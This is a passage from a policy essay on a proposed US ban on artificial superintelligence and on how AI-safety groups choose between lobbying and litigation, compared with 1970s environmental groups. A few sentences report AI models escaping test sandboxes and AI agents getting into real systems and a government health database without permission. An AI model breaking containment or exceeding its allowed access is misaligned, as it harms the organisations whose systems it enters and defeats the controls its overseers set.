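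Support from employees of AI companies helped make the bill more credible. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both supported it, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Scholz said that he was not speaking for his employer and that the most likely result of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both men's statements came out at the same time as the bill, and neither man claimed in them to have written any of the bill.

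ControlAI also works in the United States, and one similarity in wording hints that its ideas may have reached the sponsors. Its British draft and the American bill both restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, and both address AI that improves AI. Casar told reporters that the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves. But drafters in both countries could have taken these ideas from other writing about AI risk. The sponsors did not credit ControlAI, PauseAI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute in either of their two press releases.

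Most likely, a senator who already wanted to restrain AI companies responded to the incidents by taking up an idea that AI safety campaigners had made familiar. The book and the organizations may have done much to spread that idea, but giving any one of them more specific credit would require testimony or documents from the sponsors' staff.

### Support from readers and older groups

Public support through petitions looked modest in the bill's first weeks. A man who gave his name as Michael started the Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 10 September. It had 1,893 signatures around the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. That was less than a thousandth of the 2.2 million messages that *Writing Your Representatives* estimated it would take to change one outcome in Congress, although the petition was only two weeks old.

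Food & Water Watch, an older advocacy organization, also started a petition for the bill. *Congress* asks members of Congress to sponsor it and says that leading AI scientists see more than a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some of the staff of Nader's Public Citizen left to set up Food & Water Watch in 2005, so a descendant of Nader's network now supports the bill. The petition started after the sponsors had introduced the bill, so it is not evidence that Nader's network shaped the text.

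Some groups that worry about superintelligence did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the United States and China. His response suggests that the immediate pause in the bill may put off some natural allies.

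### Trump and the race with China

President Donald Trump opposes the bill's purpose as well as its details. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that in the week of the Future of Life Institute's assembly he called warnings about the need to restrain AI part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". The day before the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." This was partly rebranding, since he wanted official documents to say "super" instead of "artificial" intelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. But he also said he would not rein in the technology.

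The bill's charters and approvals would be a form of mandatory licensing, which conflicts directly with the president's policy. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures against national security risks.

Trump's main argument is that the United States is ahead of China and will lose its advantage if it slows down. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said at the United Nations. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has similarly said that if "killer robots" are inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

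Casar answered that nobody can win such a race. He argued that restrictions at home would show that the United States was serious about an agreement. They could also slow China down, because Chinese models benefit from American technology, and export controls could limit that benefit further. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear arms treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s despite their political differences.

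Reagan's example helps Sanders less than he suggests, because the treaty restricted both countries, whereas this bill would stop American development before seeking an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international deal. His point that China depends on American technology is a better answer, but its strength depends on how quickly Chinese companies could progress without new American models to learn from. If they could catch up during a pause of a year or two, the United States would have lost some of its bargaining power.

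Mark MacCarthy, a technology-law scholar at Georgetown University, objected to slowing development for a different reason. He told The National that careless product and testing designs had caused the recent problems, not improvements in AI's abilities. He therefore sees the incidents as a reason for better testing rules rather than a halt. He favours government safety tests and making companies liable for the damage their models cause.

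The incidents partly support him. MeriTalk reports that Meta's model reached the internet because of a mistake in setting up a test. Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organizations from test environments run by outside evaluators. OpenAI's case fits his argument less well, because its models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A less able model might have stayed inside the same faulty barrier, so carelessness and growing ability can both cause the same incident.

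Opponents of regulation also accuse AI companies of wanting rules that would hurt their smaller competitors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared them with AT&T, which sought regulation in 1913 and got a monopoly that lasted 70 years. He was criticizing companies that support safety rules in general, and his comparison fits a licensing system better than a ban, since a ban on superintelligence would stop the largest companies from building the product they are spending the most money on.

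### Industry money

Sanders told reporters that supporters would have to "rally the American people" to overcome a corrupt campaign finance system. Common Dreams reported that AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections.

Both opponents and supporters of AI regulation had financial backing. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The effect of this money is hard to measure because both sides had it, as on many of the issues that Baumgartner and his colleagues studied. But supporting safeguards is far from supporting Sanders's ban, so the ban's sponsors could not count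 on Anthropic's money either.

The House had no realistic chance to consider the bill before the 2026 elections, so this spending should not be credited with stopping it that year. WLRN reported that the House had only the week of 14 September left to act before a break lasting until after the elections, but Casar did not formally introduce his version until 24 September. The spending might have discouraged members from sponsoring the bill, but showing that would take evidence from the members who did not sponsor it.

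### After the midterms

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that lawmakers should not rush AI legislation. Neither version of the bill has become law. S. 5493 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

The sponsors had wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won control of Congress. On 3 November it won both the House and the Senate, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The next day Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, urged the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda.

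The election result did not clearly show support for either measure. Voters rejected data centres in several local ballots, but Tom's Hardware attributes much of the opposition to electricity prices, noise and pollution. In an AP-NORC poll before the election, 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A representative could satisfy many of these voters by regulating data centres without mentioning superintelligence.

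Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In the same speech, he acknowledged that experts' fears might be misplaced but said Congress should act in case they were right.

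Democratic control should make a hearing easier to get, because the majority party chairs the committees. Passing the bill would be much harder, because opponents could filibuster it in the Senate and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Democrats are also divided over how far to go, and several have sponsored milder bills with Republicans.

Even if a majority of the House voted for a superintelligence ban, the vote might not show that most members wanted one. Democrats could vote for it to please worried voters without expecting it to take effect while Trump is president. Some members may have voted for Nader's consumer agency for similar reasons.

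## Why the older groups sued and the AI groups lobby

Around 1970, an American charity could spend its whole budget on lawsuits but risked its tax status if it did much lobbying. Judges and Congress were also making it easier for outsiders to sue. ControlAI and PauseAI started half a century later, when the limits on lobbying were looser and the rules on who may sue in federal court were stricter. They also had no federal statute on dangerous AI models to sue under, which probably matters more than the other differences.

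### The tax advantage of a lawsuit

In 1966 Congress was considering two dams on the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon. On 9 June the Sierra Club ran newspaper advertisements against them. Readers could clip coupons and mail them to the president, the interior secretary, a House committee chairman or their own representatives, according to *IRS Revokes Sierra Club's C3 Status in 1966*, an account from the conservative think tank Capital Research Center.

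The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) responded the next day with a letter warning that it could no longer promise that gifts to the club would be tax-deductible, as Sierra Club's *In Appreciation* recounts. The campaign succeeded, and Congress dropped the dams in 1968, but the club lost its deductible status after a two-year legal fight, according to Sierra Club Foundation's *History*.

The club's leaders had prepared for this by setting up a separate foundation in 1960, because they feared the club would eventually lose its tax-deductible status by lobbying. The foundation now raised deductible gifts for education and other charitable work, while the club went on lobbying as a 501(c)(4). A group could therefore do both, but it needed two organizations and some donors willing to give without a deduction.

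The club was also supporting litigation that year. Its bulletin says it decided to file a brief for a group fighting a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River (Sierra Club, 1966). But the IRS's complaint was about the advertisements.

In 1970 the IRS put litigation by charities at risk too. On 9 October it announced a sixty-day review of charities that brought environmental, consumer and similar lawsuits, and it suspended rulings for new public-interest law firms. Environmental Law Reporter's *IRS Issues New Guidelines Applicable to Public Interest Law Firms* (1971) reports that the opponents included many members of Congress and William Ruckelshaus, who soon headed the EPA.

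The IRS gave way on 12 November, well before the sixty days were up, and issued eight guidelines for law firms that wanted charitable status. The firms had to represent a broad public interest, answer to an independent board and explain their cases to the IRS every year, and they could accept fees only under IRS-approved procedures. An IRS document shows that a 1980 ruling also accepted a group that sued in its own name under environmental statutes.

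Lobbying remained much riskier, because a charity could lose its status for "substantial" lobbying and the tax code didn't define the term. Americans United, a group for the separation of church and state, lost its charitable status this way. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the group could not sue immediately to block the decision, even though it would never recover the gifts it lost in the meantime. Foundations were also cautious, because a 1969 law taxed them on grants earmarked for lobbying. They could fund a lawsuit against an agency but not a campaign to pass a bill.

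Congress relaxed the rules in 1976, and most charities may now choose a fixed spending limit instead of the vague test. For a charity that spends $1 million a year on its charitable purposes, the limit works out as follows.

| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Total: $1,000,000 | 17.5% | $175,000 |

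The charity can spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying total, or $43,750, on urging the public to contact legislators, as the Sierra Club's coupons did. It can spend the other $825,000 on research, education or lawsuits. If it goes over the limit, it pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it loses its tax-exempt status only if it regularly overspends by more than half. The allowed share falls for larger charities, and none may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying.

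Only spending counts toward this limit, so unpaid volunteers can write to Congress without using any of it. A group organized like PauseAI could therefore lobby a great deal as a charity. Some groups may still be too cautious. Kerr argues in *The Public Lands Conservation Movement* that conservation groups weaken themselves by protecting their members' tax deductions.

Tax law explains why donors found litigation easier to support, but not why the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began suing. Its founders had stopped DDT spraying with a lawsuit before they had an organization that needed a tax status.

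### Who could sue

Until the mid-1960s, federal courts usually expected someone challenging an agency to show an economic loss or the violation of a personal legal right. People who cared about a mountain or a bird could seldom show either.

The Storm King case began to change this. In December 1965 a federal appeals court in New York held that people with a demonstrated interest in scenery, conservation and recreation could challenge the power plant's licence. The next year the D.C. Circuit let television viewers oppose the renewal of a Mississippi station's licence. In 1970 the Supreme Court set a looser general test, which required challengers to show an actual injury and an interest that the statute arguably protected. EDF won its own ruling on standing two months later.

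In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against the club, which was fighting a ski resort in California's Mineral King valley. But the Court accepted that damage to scenery or wildlife could count as an injury if the people suing used the place themselves. The club amended its complaint to mention members who hiked there. After the ruling, an environmental group with a large membership could usually find a member who met this requirement.

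Congress had meanwhile begun to authorize citizen suits. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let citizens sue polluters for violating emission limits and the EPA for failing to perform duties the act made mandatory. Plaintiffs had to give 60 days' notice and could not sue a polluter the government was already suing. The Clean Water Act of 1972 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 had similar provisions.

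Those provisions let private groups help enforce the law. A group suing over a missed deadline no longer had to show that officials had acted unreasonably, only that the deadline had passed. The pesticide statute had no citizen-suit provision, so EDF had to challenge the government's inaction on DDT through ordinary judicial review.

### Who paid the lawyers

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, which discourages people from suing for a benefit that the whole public will share, as Olson would have predicted. The Clean Air Act reduced this problem by letting judges order the other side to pay the costs of a citizen suit, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses.

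The Supreme Court limited this help in 1975. Environmental groups had delayed the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline in court, and a lower court had agreed that the pipeline company should pay their legal fees. The justices reversed that decision because no statute authorized the payment. Congress responded by writing more fee provisions. A 1980 law lets many people and small organizations that win cases against the federal government recover their fees, unless the government's position was reasonable enough to count as "substantially justified".

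Fee awards arrive only at the end of a successful case, so new groups needed money sooner. The Ford Foundation supplied much of it. It helped start the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1970 and supported EDF, the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund and other public-interest law groups. The foundation is a clear example of Walker's patrons. Its funding choices may also help explain why so many environmental groups of the period employed lawyers, since it could support their lawsuits without breaking the rule on lobbying.

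### Later limits on standing

The Supreme Court tightened the rules on who can sue in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Two members of a conservation group said that American aid projects threatened endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka, and that they hoped to return some day to see the animals. The Court found this too vague. It required plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant had caused and a court could remedy. Congress could not waive those requirements by giving every citizen a right to sue.

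Two more rulings pose a particular problem for anyone who wants to sue over the risks of AI. In 2013 the Court held that a feared future injury must be "certainly impending", and that people can't create standing by spending money to protect themselves against a speculative danger. In 2024 it rejected a challenge by doctors and medical associations to the abortion drug mifepristone, holding that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by diverting money to oppose something it dislikes.

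A person who sued in federal court over the risk of human extinction would have trouble with these rules, mainly because judges would have to decide whether an event that has never happened is imminent. The fact that everyone shares the danger is less of a problem, since the Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change in 2007. A company that an AI agent has already hacked could easily show an injury, but it might want compensation and better security rather than a halt to AI development.

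Citizen suits still work where there is a statute and a conventional injury. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's xAI in April 2026, saying the company needed Clean Air Act permits for the gas turbines that power a data centre near Memphis. The Trump administration joined the case and argued that it could have the suit dismissed. Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss it on 19 October, writing that Congress meant to let individuals sue when governments "for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the act, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports.

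Eleven days later she rejected the company's own objections, including claims that the NAACP lacked standing and that citizen suits are unconstitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Earthjustice, formerly the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, is one of the law firms representing the NAACP. Jones (2026) notes in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* that the government's argument could have weakened similar provisions in other environmental laws.

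Judge Brown had not decided whether xAI broke the law. Even a complete victory would affect the air around the data centre but not what the company's AI models can do. The company could comply by getting permits or using another source of electricity.

### What an outsider can force the government to do

No federal statute lets an outsider make an agency act against a dangerous AI model the way EDF made one act against DDT. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI. The comparison below shows the legal tools that EDF and the clean-air groups had.

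| Legal opening | DDT in 1970 | Air pollution after 1970 | AI models under federal law, 2026 | AI models under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety standard that officials must apply | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly duties to publish, report and, in Illinois, undergo audits |
| A duty that outsiders can make officials perform | Yes, notice of cancellation | Yes, with many deadlines | None against a dangerous model | No comparable duty |
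| A private right to sue violators | No | Yes | No | No express right for the general public |

Officials seem to have some power over AI models. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a "federal suspension" of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. But having that power doesn't oblige officials to use it. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law unless the statute specifies when the agency must enforce it, as the pesticide law did in EDF's case.

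Outsiders can still sue for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has done this over what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Such a suit cannot stop a model's release, but it may produce evidence for later lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' coalition got some of its best material on reactor safety this way.

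### State laws that leave enforcement to officials

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that all three leave enforcement to the state attorney general and give private people no right to sue.

The three laws differ slightly. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits, while California lets its attorney general seek penalties but doesn't expressly bar private suits, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. California also lets certain employees sue a company that punishes them for reporting dangers, and recover their lawyers' fees, but this provision gives advocacy groups no right to sue.

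Illinois legislators added the bar as an amendment, according to the Daily Herald. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Members of the public will be able to report serious safety incidents to a state agency, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If officials do nothing with a report, the person who sent it cannot sue the company under the act.

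There are good reasons to leave enforcement to an attorney general, who can choose cases consistently. Private suits might punish companies for honest disclosures or lead them to write every safety report with lawsuits in mind. The drawback is that enforcement depends on whoever holds the office. Congress addressed the same problem in 1970 by allowing citizen suits.

California's frontier-AI law contains no bar on private lawsuits, and that could matter. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, and private plaintiffs can often use it to seek an injunction over a breach of another law that they couldn't enforce directly. It's unclear whether that would work for the frontier-AI law, since a company could argue that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce it.

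### AI safety cases already in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco state court under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as the other plaintiffs. Public Citizen belongs to Nader's generation of advocacy groups. The Alliance for Secure AI had wanted something more measured than the Sanders and Casar bill, but it is now seeking a drastic order. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the order would bar the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model.

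The groups argue that the companies' conduct violates California's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorized access to computers. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community. They cite as evidence the companies' own warnings and a series of incidents, such as AI agents getting into an Australian government health database without permission.

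Their choice of court makes sense given the standing rules. Swenson reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. Under the US Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, that would be a weak basis for standing in federal court. But federal standing rules don't bind state courts, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organization can sometimes sue under this statute because it spent money responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

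Even if the plaintiffs established standing, a judge would face the harder task of using a general business law to limit an industry, with no statute specifying what would make a more capable model safe enough. The court could consider actual harms from the incidents of 2026, but most of them could also justify a narrower order about testing and security. A freeze therefore looks unlikely, though the case might still produce internal documents or a ruling on whether uncontrolled AI agents are a public nuisance.

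State attorneys general are better placed to sue because they can enforce their states' laws without showing an injury of their own. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to children. In September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

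Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they allege deceptive marketing and public nuisance. One of their demands is to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That demand resembles part of the Sanders and Casar bill, but the states' main complaint is about what ChatGPT tells vulnerable users. A judge who accepted their claims about children might see little connection between those claims and self-improving models.

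Other cases start from an injury to a particular person. In 2024 lawyers at Tech Justice Law filed a wrongful-death case for Megan Garcia against the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes an approach that uses established law such as product liability and consumer protection. Cases like Garcia's avoid most arguments about standing and can push companies to change a product's design. But they can do this only after someone has been hurt, so they are little use against a danger that might kill everyone.

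Some AI litigation defends existing laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which also represents the plaintiffs in San Francisco, filed a brief supporting a California law that requires AI developers to summarize their training data. According to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), 28 scholars and civil society groups joined the brief. xAI claims the law violates its freedom of speech, but a trial court had refused to block the law while the case continued.

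AI companies and their customers can also use the courts. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A privacy group complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but the order of events does not prove it.

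In another suit, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If that argument succeeds, companies may be afraid to coordinate a pause voluntarily, and advocates of a pause would have a stronger reason to ask for a statute.

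Groups worried about AI also sue, as the San Francisco case shows, so the contrast with the older groups is no longer sharp. They sue mostly under laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. ControlAI and PauseAI are not plaintiffs in the San Francisco case.

### The argument for lobbying first

Courts mainly apply existing laws, so a campaign for something no law requires may do better to start with legislators. Zero Population Growth was in that position, and so is ControlAI with the ban it wants. EDF is a poor model for such groups because it already had a statute to use.

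Suing too early can also do damage, because a lost case creates a precedent that opponents can use, as Nader found in his lawsuit over reactor cooling, while a legislature that rejects a bill can pass it the following year. Litigation is also slow. EDF got the order against DDT more than two and a half years after petitioning the government, whereas companies now replace their leading AI models within months. Lobbying has not been faster so far, but a statute could cover models that nobody has built yet.

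The argument for lobbying rather than suing is even stronger in Britain, where ControlAI began. Britain has no frontier-AI statute to enforce, and its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. The losing party also usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs, so a small group would risk a lot of money on a case with little legal basis.

In the United States, the choice between suing and lobbying is less strict, because different organizations can do each and the 1976 rules let one charity do some of both. Lawsuits can also help lobbyists by uncovering documents and putting company officials under oath. Groups that lobby first risk getting safety rules that outsiders have no means to enforce, as the state laws show. A group that expects officials to lose interest, as Downs's attention cycle suggests they might, has reason to ask for compulsory duties, a right to sue and payment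 of legal fees while the bill can still be amended.

Lobbying in Washington could also decide whether the California lawsuit can continue. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill on AI, would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers but would preserve "generally applicable law". That phrase seems to protect a suit under the Unfair Competition Law. By December 2026 one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state AI laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Congress instead changed the wording to override more state law, the four nonprofits could lose the legal basis for their suit before a judge ruled on the merits.
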